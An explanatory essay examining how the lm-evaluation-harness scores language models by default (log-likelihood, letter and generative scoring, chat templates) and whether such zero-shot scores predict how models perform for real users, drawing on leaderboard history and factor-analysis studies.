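# Do zero-shot lm-evaluation-harness scores with default prompts predict how language models perform in use?

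## How the harness turns a question into a score

The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval) is an open-source program that runs language models through standard tests and scores them. A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, maintains lm-eval. According to the project's package page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, it includes more than 60 academic tests, with hundreds of subtasks and variants. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, built its Open LLM Leaderboard on the harness. Hundreds of papers have used it, and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, run it internally. NVIDIA also offers harness tests through its own evaluation service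 (*LM Harness Evaluation Type*).

EleutherAI is still developing the harness. It published the current stable release, 0.4.13, on 31 August 2026, and has released a development preview of version 0.5 that reorganises how users write prompts.

Many papers report the lm-eval scores a model gets with no solved examples in the prompt and with the harness's default wording. Readers often take these scores as a guide to how well the model will perform in use. Whether they should is an empirical question, but it helps to know first how the harness produces the scores, because on many of the best-known tests the model never writes an answer.

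### Models, prompts and defaults

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the first half of a news story, it will produce something like the second half. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and hold a conversation. Nearly everyone who talks to an AI system is using an instruction-tuned model, but many of the tools for testing language models date from when there were only base models.

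The prompt is the text given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains the question but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. The harness uses zero examples by default, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, but an individual task can set another number. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that leaving the setting out may therefore give different results from asking for zero examples. NVIDIA's sample configuration for one science test uses 25 examples, so a score from that run is not a zero-shot score.

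Each test also needs a layout, which determines whether the word "Question:" comes before the question, whether the prompt lists the answer options, and what the last line is. The default template is the layout a harness task uses unless the user changes it.

The questions have options because free-form answers are hard to mark automatically. Three models could answer a question about France's capital with "Paris", "It's Paris, of course" and "the city on the Seine where the president lives", and a marking program would have to recognise these as the same answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of the field and points out that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids the problem because a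 program can mark each answer against a single correct option.

Biderman and her co-authors, who build and maintain lm-eval, set its defaults to the procedure that people who train language models broadly agree on, if there is one. Otherwise they use the test's official implementation if it has a clear one, then whatever evaluators broadly agree on, and finally the common version they prefer. They put model trainers first partly because trainers are hard to persuade and often keep their models private, so anyone who wants comparable numbers has to copy their methods. EleutherAI says on the package page that it also seeks agreement because people will compare numbers across papers whatever the maintainers advise, and shared procedures limit the harm.

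This is a sensible policy for research infrastructure, but the list does not include resemblance to ordinary use. Many of the older tests came without a prompt because their creators expected researchers to train a model on sample questions first. Later researchers had to work out how to put the questions to a model that simply continues text. For many tasks, the harness adopted the wording that OpenAI's researchers had used for GPT-3 in 2020.

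### One question in four formats

The 0.5 preview names four common layouts, and EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* shows each one with the same question about the capital of France. The versions below use the same layouts with a slightly reworded question, and omit the correct answer from the end so that they contain only the model's input.

The format called "mcqa", for multiple-choice question answering, shows the options with letters:

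```
Question: Which city is the capital of France?
A. London
B. Paris
C. Madrid
D. Berlin
Answer:
```

Here the harness looks up the probability that the model assigns to each of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text, without having the model write anything, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. This is called letter scoring. It is one kind of log-likelihood scoring, in which the harness takes the option with the highest probability as the answer.

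The "cloze" format drops the list:

```
Question: Which city is the capital of France?
Answer:
```

In option-text scoring, the harness measures the probability of "Berlin", "Madrid", "Paris" and "London", each as a continuation of that same short prompt. The model can't compare the options, because none of them is in the prompt and the harness scores each one separately. A question like "Which of these is largest?" makes little sense here, since "these" refers to nothing.

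With "generate", the model writes a response. The prompt opens with an instruction to pick the best of the four candidates, then gives the question and the lettered options as in mcqa. Where the mcqa prompt ends with "Answer:", this one ends with an instruction to finish the response with "The best answer is" and one of the letters.

The harness searches the model's text for the answer letter and checks it against the key. A model can be marked wrong for choosing Madrid, or for choosing Paris, the correct answer, in wording that the search misses.

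The fourth format is called "cot", short for "chain of thought", the practice of having a model reason in writing before it answers. The prompt tells the model to "reason step by step to find the final answer", gives the question after the word "Problem:", and asks the model to end its response with "The final answer is" followed by its solution.

This time the model gets no options. It has to produce "Paris" itself, and the harness has to extract the answer from the reply and mark it. This is generative scoring, and "generate" and "cot" are both forms of it.

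So one trivia question yields four tests, which differ in whether the model can see the answer options, whether it may reason, and whether it has to write its answer. Biderman and colleagues found gaps of more than 20 points between two common layouts for the same model on the same questions.

### From probabilities to a score

For log-likelihood scoring the arithmetic is short. Call the prompt x and the option y, and suppose that y consists of m tokens. The probability of the whole option is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first, and so on. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so the harness works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

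```
log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)
```

The result is the option's log-likelihood, which is zero or negative. The closer it is to zero, the more probable the option. Calculating it takes little compute because, as Biderman and colleagues explain, the harness joins the option to the prompt and runs the combined text through the model once. That pass gives the probability of each token given the text before it, and the harness adds up the logarithms of the probabilities for the option's tokens.

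The harness takes the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. Accuracy, which it labels "acc", is the share of questions where that answer matches the key.

Long options are at a disadvantage under this rule, since each extra token brings another factor below one. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

```
normalised score = log P(y | x) ÷ number of characters in y
```

The harness again takes the highest value as the answer and reports the resulting accuracy as "acc_norm". EleutherAI's *Your First Task* notes that multiple-choice tasks get both figures automatically unless the task's author specifies otherwise.

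An invented example shows how the two can differ. The question is still about the capital of France, in the cloze format, and two of the options are "Paris" and "The city of Lyon". Suppose "Paris" is a single token with a log probability of -2.0. The four tokens of "The city of Lyon" might have log probabilities of -2.5, -0.7, -0.1 and -0.7, which add up to -4.0.

| Option | Log-likelihood | Characters | Log-likelihood per character |
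|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | -2.0 | 5 | -0.40 |
| The city of Lyon | -4.0 | 16 | -0.25 |

On the raw score, "Paris" wins with a log-likelihood of -2.0, a probability of about 14%, against -4.0, or just under 2%, for "The city of Lyon". After dividing by length, "The city of Lyon" wins, and the harness marks the model wrong even though its probabilities haven't changed. This happens because "of" is close to certain after "The city", so it adds length while barely lowering the option's probability. Normalisation removes a penalty on long options but favours wordy, predictable ones. Neither rule is correct in general, which is presumably why the harness prints both scores.

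With letter scoring the problem disappears. Every label is one character long, so dividing changes nothing, and "acc" and "acc_norm" must agree.

The division can noticeably change the score on a real test. EleutherAI's *Quickstart* includes a sample result for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on HellaSwag, where each question has four possible endings. Raw accuracy is 0.2891 and normalised accuracy is 0.3108, a difference of about two percentage points with the same model, questions and prompt. Blind guessing would score about 0.25, so this difference is a large part of GPT-2's margin above chance.

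Each figure in the sample comes with a standard error of about 0.0045, which the harness estimates by resampling the questions. Biderman and colleagues explain that this measures how much the score might change if the test had drawn other questions of the same kind. The "± 0.0045" beside a score does not include variation from other wordings or scoring rules.

For every option, the harness records a log-likelihood and a yes-or-no value that EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* labels "is_greedy". The value is yes if the model would have written exactly that option by taking the most probable token at each step. Multiple-choice accuracy ignores this value and compares the options only with each other, so the selected option may not be what the model would have written.

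### What the best-known tasks do by default

Five tests appear often in papers that report lm-eval scores. ARC has school science questions, divided into an Easy set and a Challenge set. HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. PIQA gives small practical problems, each with two possible solutions. WinoGrande has sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects.

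It would be easy to get their default formats wrong. In its table of formats EleutherAI lists mcqa as best for "Standard A/B/C/D benchmarks" and names ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag as examples. That is advice to people who choose a format. The built-in tasks do not switch to it: EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*, which covers the move from version 0.4 to 0.5, promises that all existing task files go on working unmodified, and those files contain their own templates. In the 0.4 series the templates work like this:

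| Task | What is in the prompt | What the harness scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy and Challenge) | "Question:", the question, "Answer:" | The text of each option |
| HellaSwag | The start of the scene | The text of each ending |
| PIQA | "Question:", the problem, "Answer:" | The text of each solution |
| WinoGrande | The sentence as far as the blank, with one candidate filled in | The rest of the sentence, once for each candidate |
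| MMLU | A line naming the subject, the question, the lettered options, "Answer:" | The letters A, B, C and D |

ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA use option-text scoring, and MMLU uses letter scoring. WinoGrande uses a different method. For the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big," the harness builds one prompt that ends in "because the trophy" and another that ends in "because the suitcase", then compares how probable "was too big" is after each. The scored text is the same both times, so its length cannot affect the comparison.

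BlackSamorez posted a lightly adapted copy of the ARC Challenge task to Hugging Face (*CloverLM / lm_eval /arc_challenge.yaml*). It uses the bare "Question: … Answer:" prompt and scores the text of each option. It also reports a third kind of accuracy, based on how much including the question raises an option's log-likelihood. Borchmann (2025) argues in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* that the Challenge set looks so much harder than the Easy set for modern models mainly because the usual set-up prevents them from comparing the choices.

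In the GPT-2 sample, HellaSwag's raw and normalised accuracy differ, which shows that the harness scores whole endings rather than single letters. One ending that NVIDIA prints is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and the wrong endings are just as grammatical. MMLU is the newest of the five and, according to Biderman and colleagues, the only one still usually run as its original paper describes. The official MMLU score counts every question equally, but some people average the 57 subject scores instead, which shifts the result by several percentage points.

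An average over these five tests therefore mixes two or three kinds of measurement. A paper that gives only "zero-shot, default settings" doesn't explain this. Readers can check a particular version of the software by adding the option `--write_out`, which prints the prompts for the first few questions.

### The missing chat template

An instruction-tuned model is trained on text in which special markers show where the user's message begins and where the assistant's reply should start. The arrangement of these markers is the model's chat template. Chat products add the markers to every message automatically, without showing them to the user.

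The harness does not apply a model's chat template unless the user asks for it. EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, which reproduces the source code, shows `apply_chat_template` set to "False" by default. An instruction-tuned model on default settings therefore gets the same bare "Question: … Answer:" text as a base model. The program checks the model's name and settings for "inst" or "chat" and, if it finds either, logs a warning that recommends the template, but the run continues regardless. Google's gemma-4-31B-it is instruction-tuned, which is what "it" stands for, but its name contains neither string, so by this rule it would not trigger the warning.

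The option `--apply_chat_template` turns the template on. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains that the harness then puts the question inside the user's turn, opens the assistant's turn, and measures each answer choice as the beginning of the assistant's reply. It also drops the space that it would otherwise put before the answer choice. A system instruction, which a chat product gives its model before the conversation starts, is a separate option and is also absent by default. When instruction-tuned models do worse than expected, a missing template is one of the first things EleutherAI tells users to check.

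Researchers sometimes leave the chat template off on purpose. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) ran 30 openly available models, most of them instruction-tuned, on a new set of quiz questions in lm-eval. They scored the options by log-likelihood and used no chat template in their main experiments, because some of the models did not have one and they wanted the same procedure for all 30. As a result, they tested many of the models in a way nobody would normally use them. They also report results with templates in an appendix.

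Log-likelihood scoring also leaves out reasoning. Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they reply, often in a separate "thinking" mode, but in this kind of scoring the option has to follow the prompt directly. Since version 0.4.12, of May 2026, the harness has blocked thinking mode on multiple-choice tasks. Before that, the combination failed silently, according to the release notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*.

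### Models with no such score

To compute a log-likelihood, the harness needs the probability that the model assigns to text the harness supplies. This is easy to get from a model running on the user's own computer. The harness reaches commercial models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, so the measurements it can make depend on what the API returns.

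Language model APIs have two main types of endpoint. A completion endpoint takes a plain string and continues it, and some also return probabilities for the text they were sent. A chat-completion endpoint takes a list of messages and returns a reply. According to EleutherAI, log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, do not run on chat-completion endpoints. This is true even if a service reports probabilities for the words the model writes, because the harness also needs probabilities for the other answer options, such as "Berlin" and "Madrid".

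The best-known commercial assistants have no default ARC, HellaSwag or MMLU score of the kind described here, and nobody outside the companies can produce one with lm-eval, because the harness can't get the log probabilities it needs. EleutherAI's list of supported services marks every model behind OpenAI's chat-completion endpoint "no logprobs", and Anthropic's models too. Google's Gemini has no entry of its own. A user could reach it through LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 providers, but that entry is marked the same way. OpenAI's older completion endpoint does return log probabilities, but the sample command for it uses davinci-002, a base model.

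Outsiders can have these models write answers, then score the answers. Biderman and colleagues point out that this adds variation from the prompt format and from how answers are extracted, and that the alternative is to trust the developer's own figures. Either way, a table that lists an open model's log-likelihood score beside a commercial model's written-answer score compares two procedures as well as two models.

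For this reason, almost all the evidence on default harness scores is about models whose weights anyone can download. An instruction-tuned model of this kind can have both kinds of score, because its user can run it locally or behind a completion endpoint, with the chat template on or off.

### The test beside an ordinary request

When somebody types "whats the capital of france, need it for a crossword, 5 letters" into a chat app, the app adds its hidden instructions and the chat template's markers. The model may reason or search the web before it writes a reply, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. The person can ask again if the reply is no good.

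In the default cloze test, the question is tidy and complete, the prompt has no instructions or chat markers, and the model writes nothing. The harness ignores settings that control randomness, because this is a log-likelihood task. The right answer is always among the candidates, so a model cannot give a wrong answer that the test's writers did not anticipate, and it gets no credit for saying that it does not know. The score does not measure the tone, length or helpfulness of a reply. Biderman and colleagues say that the prompts of popular knowledge tests look much more like exam questions for humans than like the way people use language models, and they urge researchers to build tests closer to real settings.

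The score can still have some predictive value even though the test differs from real use. School exams are not much like jobs, but their results carry some information about who will do a job well. A claim of prediction has to be fairly specific, though, because "predicts performance in use" can mean at least three different things.

The most demanding kind of prediction is of level, meaning how well a model will do. For a model that gets 60% on a harness test, the prediction would be that it will handle about 60% of similar requests from users. Even within the test, though, a score can overstate what the model knows. On a four-option test, a model that knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest would get about half right, since about a quarter of its guesses would succeed.

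Ranking models is less demanding than predicting how well each will perform, because the score only has to show which of two models is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models score 40, 50 and 60% in the harness and satisfy users on 70, 80 and 90% of requests. The harness ranks them correctly but understates each satisfaction rate by 30 percentage points. Its scores would help someone choose among the three, but not someone deciding whether any of them is good enough for customers to use.

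An engineer might also compress a model to fit on a cheaper machine, then run the same test before and after to check whether compression harmed it. Both runs use the same questions, template and scoring rule, so many of the distortions described above may cancel out. But compression may also damage something the test doesn't measure, such as the ability to keep a long answer coherent, and then the two scores could be identical even though the model got worse.

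Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another, and the evidence for each comes from different sources. Hardly any studies directly compare a default lm-eval score with a record of what happened when people used the model. Most examine one link between the two: the scoring method, the wording of the prompt, which replies people prefer, the effect of altering a model, the step from an API to a chat product, or how well test questions match what users ask for.

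## The case for default harness scores as a guide

The first argument for default scores is that comparisons between models can mislead when everyone picks their own settings. Biderman and colleagues ran five base models zero-shot on ARC Challenge, once in the cloze format and once with lettered options. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first and 72.4% in the second. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company, scored 56.7% and 81.3%. Mixtral scored higher in both formats, but a reader who took Mistral's lettered score from one paper and Mixtral's cloze score from another would put the smaller model almost 16 points ahead.

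This can happen with real papers. None of the other formats that Biderman and her co-authors tried gives numbers like the published ARC results for Mistral, Mixtral and Llama, so they believe the developers used the lettered format without saying so. Companies also have a motive to choose a flattering set-up, since they use scores to attract customers and investors. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind a rival testing program called HELM, makes the same complaint about MMLU scores and gives a Google blog post on Gemini Ultra as an example.

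With a published default, the developer no longer makes that choice. If researchers name the harness task and version number, anyone can run the same test on another model. The two scores then come from the same procedure, though they may still be poor measures of usefulness.

### The 2023 MMLU dispute

Hugging Face founded the Open LLM Leaderboard for this reason. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says that one of the company's teams had found it nearly impossible to compare published models, because papers and press releases gave scores without code or with prompts tuned to suit the model. The leaderboard tested every model with one fixed version of lm-eval.

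In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on the leaderboard's MMLU test than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap by running eight models through three programs: the harness, HELM and the code from MMLU's creators, which Meta had adapted. All three put five solved examples in the prompt, so none of these scores is zero-shot. The prompts differed by only a few words.

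The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took whatever the model would write next, so a model got no credit if it gave some other word a higher probability than all four letters. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
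|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points in the harness. Falcon-40B lost only three, which took it from third place to first.

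The order of the models changed less than their scores did, although Hugging Face stressed both changes. The rank correlation between the original code and the harness works out at 0.79, where 1 means the same order. Under the original code, the bottom three models also scored within two points of blind guessing, so their order means little. Among the other five, Falcon-40B's jump is the only change in order. Either column would have given a rough idea of which models were strong, but the top model was different in each.

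Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. Hugging Face concluded that readers can learn almost nothing from the label "MMLU" alone about whether two scores are comparable, and that the field therefore needs open, standard programs. This is fair, but the leaderboard was already using an open, standard program. Scores from before the correction were comparable with each other, as were scores from after it, but the two sets were not comparable, so readers need to know the harness version to interpret a default score.

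The same problem gradually returned because Hugging Face kept its version of lm-eval fixed while EleutherAI kept changing the program. People who ran newer versions themselves got different results from the leaderboard's. By then the leaderboard was popular enough to be worth gaming, with more than two million visitors in ten months. Biderman and colleagues report that some people trained models to suit its format, down to the separator characters in a particular version of the harness.

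In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard because models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and some had probably seen test questions in training. The six new tests were harder, and some required written answers. Hugging Face also worked with EleutherAI to add support for chat templates. On 14 March 2025 a user called burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their replies, as the first place to look for the best model. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. Its replacement, Community Evals, lets each test have its own leaderboard and collects scores from the models' pages, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026)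 describes.

### Why researchers like log-likelihood scoring

Any shared procedure would make scores comparable. Log-likelihood scoring, the harness's most common procedure, has other attractions for people who have to run many tests.

Default harness scoring takes little compute. Biderman and colleagues point out that single-token options can be scored together in one pass through the model, so an MMLU question with four letter options needs only one pass. A model that writes its answer needs a pass for every token, so a 300-token explanation takes about 300 passes, though each pass after the first is smaller. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard on its own computers when they were otherwise idle, and by mid-2024 it had tested more than 7,400 models.

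Log-likelihood scoring also works on base models, which often don't follow instructions about how to answer. For these models, scoring the text of each option can reveal knowledge that a more exam-like test would miss. GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model from EleutherAI, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in this cloze format and 26.5% with lettered options, which is close to chance. Biderman and her co-authors found that the model was failing to follow the lettered format. They write that if the lettered format had been standard, they might have concluded that their training data was garbage and wasted many hours of staff and computer time on the wrong problem.

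Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) give a fuller defence in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*. They wrote 1,500 new questions in graduate-level computational mathematics, each with three options, and tested open models zero-shot in lm-eval by ranking the options' log-likelihoods, adjusted for length. They chose this method because no program has to extract the answer from a sentence like "The correct answer is (c)", the result does not depend on random choices of words, and the order of the options, which can sway a model that writes its answer, has less influence.

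The first reason is the strongest, and the leaderboard's history supports it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written answers, the harness cut each reply off at a colon. Several models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01-ai, scored zero and later did well on harder problems. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes passed on a report that the program had counted correct maths answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as invalid. The maintainers replied that the model was not following the format of the solved examples.

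Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the company re-marked the hard maths answers of all 3,751 models submitted to the second leaderboard. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Log-likelihood scoring cannot misread a model's reply, because the model does not write one.

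The other two reasons are weaker. A written answer is also close to repeatable if the model always picks the most probable token, and Raimondi and colleagues used that setting for the commercial models in their own study. The order of the options is irrelevant only when the prompt does not list them. MMLU's prompt does, so a model can still favour the first letter.

Raimondi and colleagues also had to give up comparability, because they could not score the commercial models by log-likelihood. Those models instead had to write a number from 0 to 2 inside a special tag, and got no credit for answers that broke the format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9% this way, and the open Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4% by log-likelihood. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the open model is approaching the commercial ones. That may be true, but a 1.5-point gap between scores from two different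 procedures is weak evidence for it.

### One ability behind many scores

The argument linking default scores to performance in use is statistical. If a single general ability accounts for most of how well language models perform, any reasonable test will reflect it and rank models roughly as users would.

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Across eight tests, including ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU, every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Among the 19 models with complete results on another set of five tests, one underlying dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general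 factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten tests. However, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, needed three factors rather than one.

Models can also keep their ranking when the questions change. *YourBench* (2025), which describes a program for generating tests from documents, reports that eight models ranked in the same order on new MMLU-style questions as on the old ones when their scores were averaged across seven subjects. The correlation was only 0.38 when each model's score in each subject was counted separately.

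A little algebra shows how far the argument goes. Let x be a model's test score and y its usefulness to people, both measured from their averages:

```
x = g + e
y = g + f
```

Here g is general ability, e is everything else that affects the test score, such as the prompt format, and f is everything else that affects usefulness, such as tone. Suppose that g, e and f are unrelated to each other. The correlation between x and y is then:

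```
r = Var(g) ÷ √[ (Var(g) + Var(e)) × (Var(g) + Var(f)) ]
```

Var stands for variance, a measure of how much something differs from model to model. If the variance of g is 1 and the variances of e and f are 0.25 each, the correlation is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80, so the test is a good guide.

If we compare only models of similar ability, so that the variance of g is 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.29, even though the test and the users are the same. If all the quantities follow a bell curve, the ranking of two randomly chosen models will be the same on the test and among users about 80% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

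The second case is closer to the choice most people face, which is among four or five recent models that fit on the same machine. Hardly anyone needs a test to choose between GPT-2 and a current model. A high correlation across the whole history of the field is weak evidence that the scores can guide the choice among recent models.

Krakauer similarly notes that mixing early models, which are bad at everything, with late ones, which are good at everything, inflates the correlations in his own data. When he looked at four tests one period at a time, the leading dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The last group has only four models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) has firmer evidence from hundreds of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.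 Shortened versions of a test agree with the full test more often when the models are further apart in performance.

Averaging several tests helps. In the example with similar models, averaging eight tests with independent errors would raise the correlation with usefulness from 0.29 to 0.47. Adding more tests could never raise it above 0.53, because averaging does not remove f. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) also finds a benefit in real scores. For closely ranked recent models, using more tests gave better predictions of which model would do better on a further test.

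But averaging removes only errors that differ from test to test. If five tests all use log-likelihood scoring, and that method favours a certain model, the average will favour it too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 53 instruction-tuned models write answers to 56 tests, zero-shot, and found that the rankings depended partly on how the answers were marked. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked the models about as similarly as two tests of reasoning did, which fits the idea of a general ability. But tests with free-form replies marked by another language model (an LLM judge) mostly formed a group of their own. Whether two tests both used a judge predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

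Some of the judged tests were about refusing harmful requests, so subject matter may explain part of that split. Desai and colleagues also did not use log-likelihood scoring. Still, users get free-form replies, and the model doesn't write any reply when it is scored on ARC or HellaSwag with default settings.

It is also unclear what g measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for model size. Larger models may well be more useful, in which case the score would still predict use. But it would do so largely by reflecting model size, which is already in most open models' names.

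All these studies compare tests with other tests. They support the assumption that x contains a large amount of g, but they don't measure usefulness. Evidence of how much g usefulness contains has to come from elsewhere, such as Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison of benchmark scores with people's preferences in conversation.

### A smaller claim

The harness's maintainers do not claim that its scores predict performance in use. Biderman and colleagues write that people almost never care about a model's actual score on a test, and they doubt that multiple-choice knowledge tests predict how a model will perform once deployed. They call lm-eval research infrastructure and say its default prompts are for people who want a clean comparison with earlier work.

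Suppose a researcher trains two small base models on equal amounts of text, filtering out low-quality pages for only one of them. If the model trained on filtered text scores three points higher on average in the same version of the harness, that is useful evidence about filtering, even though nobody will chat with either model. Default scores suit this comparison because both runs share a set-up. The comparison can still mislead if the filter happens to keep more exam papers, since the model might then have learned the test's format rather than anything about its subjects.

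Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, by a writer who worked on the leaderboard in its early days, makes a similar case. The leaderboard began as an internal tool for checking experiments and became a way to discover new models, and the writer doubts that any of its users were being meaningfully misled. But using it to discover models is more ambitious than using it to check experiments, because someone who downloads the top model is relying on the ranking to hold outside the test.

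Kearns says that AI researchers mostly report test results as if they were capabilities, describing a good score on maths problems, for example, as an ability to reason mathematically. He cites three well-known papers in support but does not count how many papers do this.

Raimondi and colleagues' paper shows how easily this happens. They ran a controlled comparison, at least among the open models, but in their subtitle they ask whether language models are ready for higher-level maths. They attribute low scores in vector calculus to persistent trouble with calculations that take many steps. But the open models had no chance to write any steps, and the commercial ones were told to write only the answer.

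## The case against: faulty scoring or the wrong test

Critics of scores like these question whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether it represents how people use models. *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two doubts.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer schoolchildren's science questions and looks at ARC scores. One critic would say that the ARC questions are fine, but that the model should write its answers and someone should mark them. Another would say that this still leaves out the app and the children, who ask vague questions and misread replies. A new scoring program might satisfy the first critic, but the second wants a different kind of study.

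### Letting the model write

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber draw on a century of research into exams for people. They argue that multiple-choice questions test validation, the ability to recognise a good answer. A model needs that skill to mark another model's work or rank search results, but writing an essay or a program takes generation. Balepur and co-authors cite studies in which models' choices disagree with what they write, so a model that recognises good answers may not produce them.

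Multiple-choice questions also need one correct answer, which is awkward when they test common sense, morals or culture. In one study, people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. In one of its examples, Ash passes a test after failing it the first time, and the options for how Ash feels include "accomplished" and "proud". The marked answer is "accomplished", but people found "proud" more plausible. PIQA also tests common sense, so it may have the same problem.

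Their third objection is that multiple-choice questions, though good for testing whether students can recall and apply facts, are hard to write so that they require analysis or original thought. Students can pick the right option without fully understanding the subject, as their free-form answers sometimes show.

Balepur and colleagues also compare tests with use. By their count, 79% of the tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard were multiple choice, as were 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 32% of those in HELM. They estimate that only 7.2% of the requests in ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, asked the model to evaluate or compare something. These figures show a mismatch in format between tests and use, but the tests might still predict performance. For example, a multiple-choice question about the capital of France might predict whether a chatbot answers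 correctly when someone asks without giving it options.

Their main remedy is to remove the options, have the model write a short answer and compare it with the answer key. They also suggest keeping the options but asking for an explanation. In their example, a model answers that heat, light and sound are all forms of "fuel", but correctly describes them as forms of energy in its explanation. A marker who read the explanation could give partial credit.

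For questions that stay multiple choice, they recommend fresh material that models can't have seen in training and the checklists that exam writers use to catch ambiguous questions. They also suggest item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models get a question right more often than strong ones, its answer key may well be wrong.

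A further proposal is to deduct marks for wrong answers. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point makes blind guessing worth nothing on average. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed at the rest would then score about 33% instead of 50%. But if every model has to answer every question, the new score is just

```
(4 × accuracy − 1) ÷ 3
```

and the models stay in the same order. The penalty can change the ranking only if models may decline to answer, which Balepur and her co-authors propose but the harness's multiple-choice accuracy does not allow.

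*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) implements the write-then-mark approach. The model is given only the question and writes a reply. A second model is then given the question, the reply and the correct answer, and checks whether the reply matches the correct answer.

They argue against showing options because the options can give the answer away. They trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU and 87% of the time on HellaSwag, compared with about 25% for guessing. A high score is therefore possible without understanding the question, though models that weren't trained to exploit such clues may not use them.

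The check on the marking used hard maths problems that a rule-based program can mark reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, answer matching agreed with that program at 0.97 or better, while ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26 and option-text scoring 0.07. These figures measure agreement on one model's individual answers, not how well each method ranks different models.

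### Errors in marking

The best reply to these arguments is that written answers avoid the scoring problem but are hard to mark. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) points out that marking open answers can be difficult and subjective even for people.

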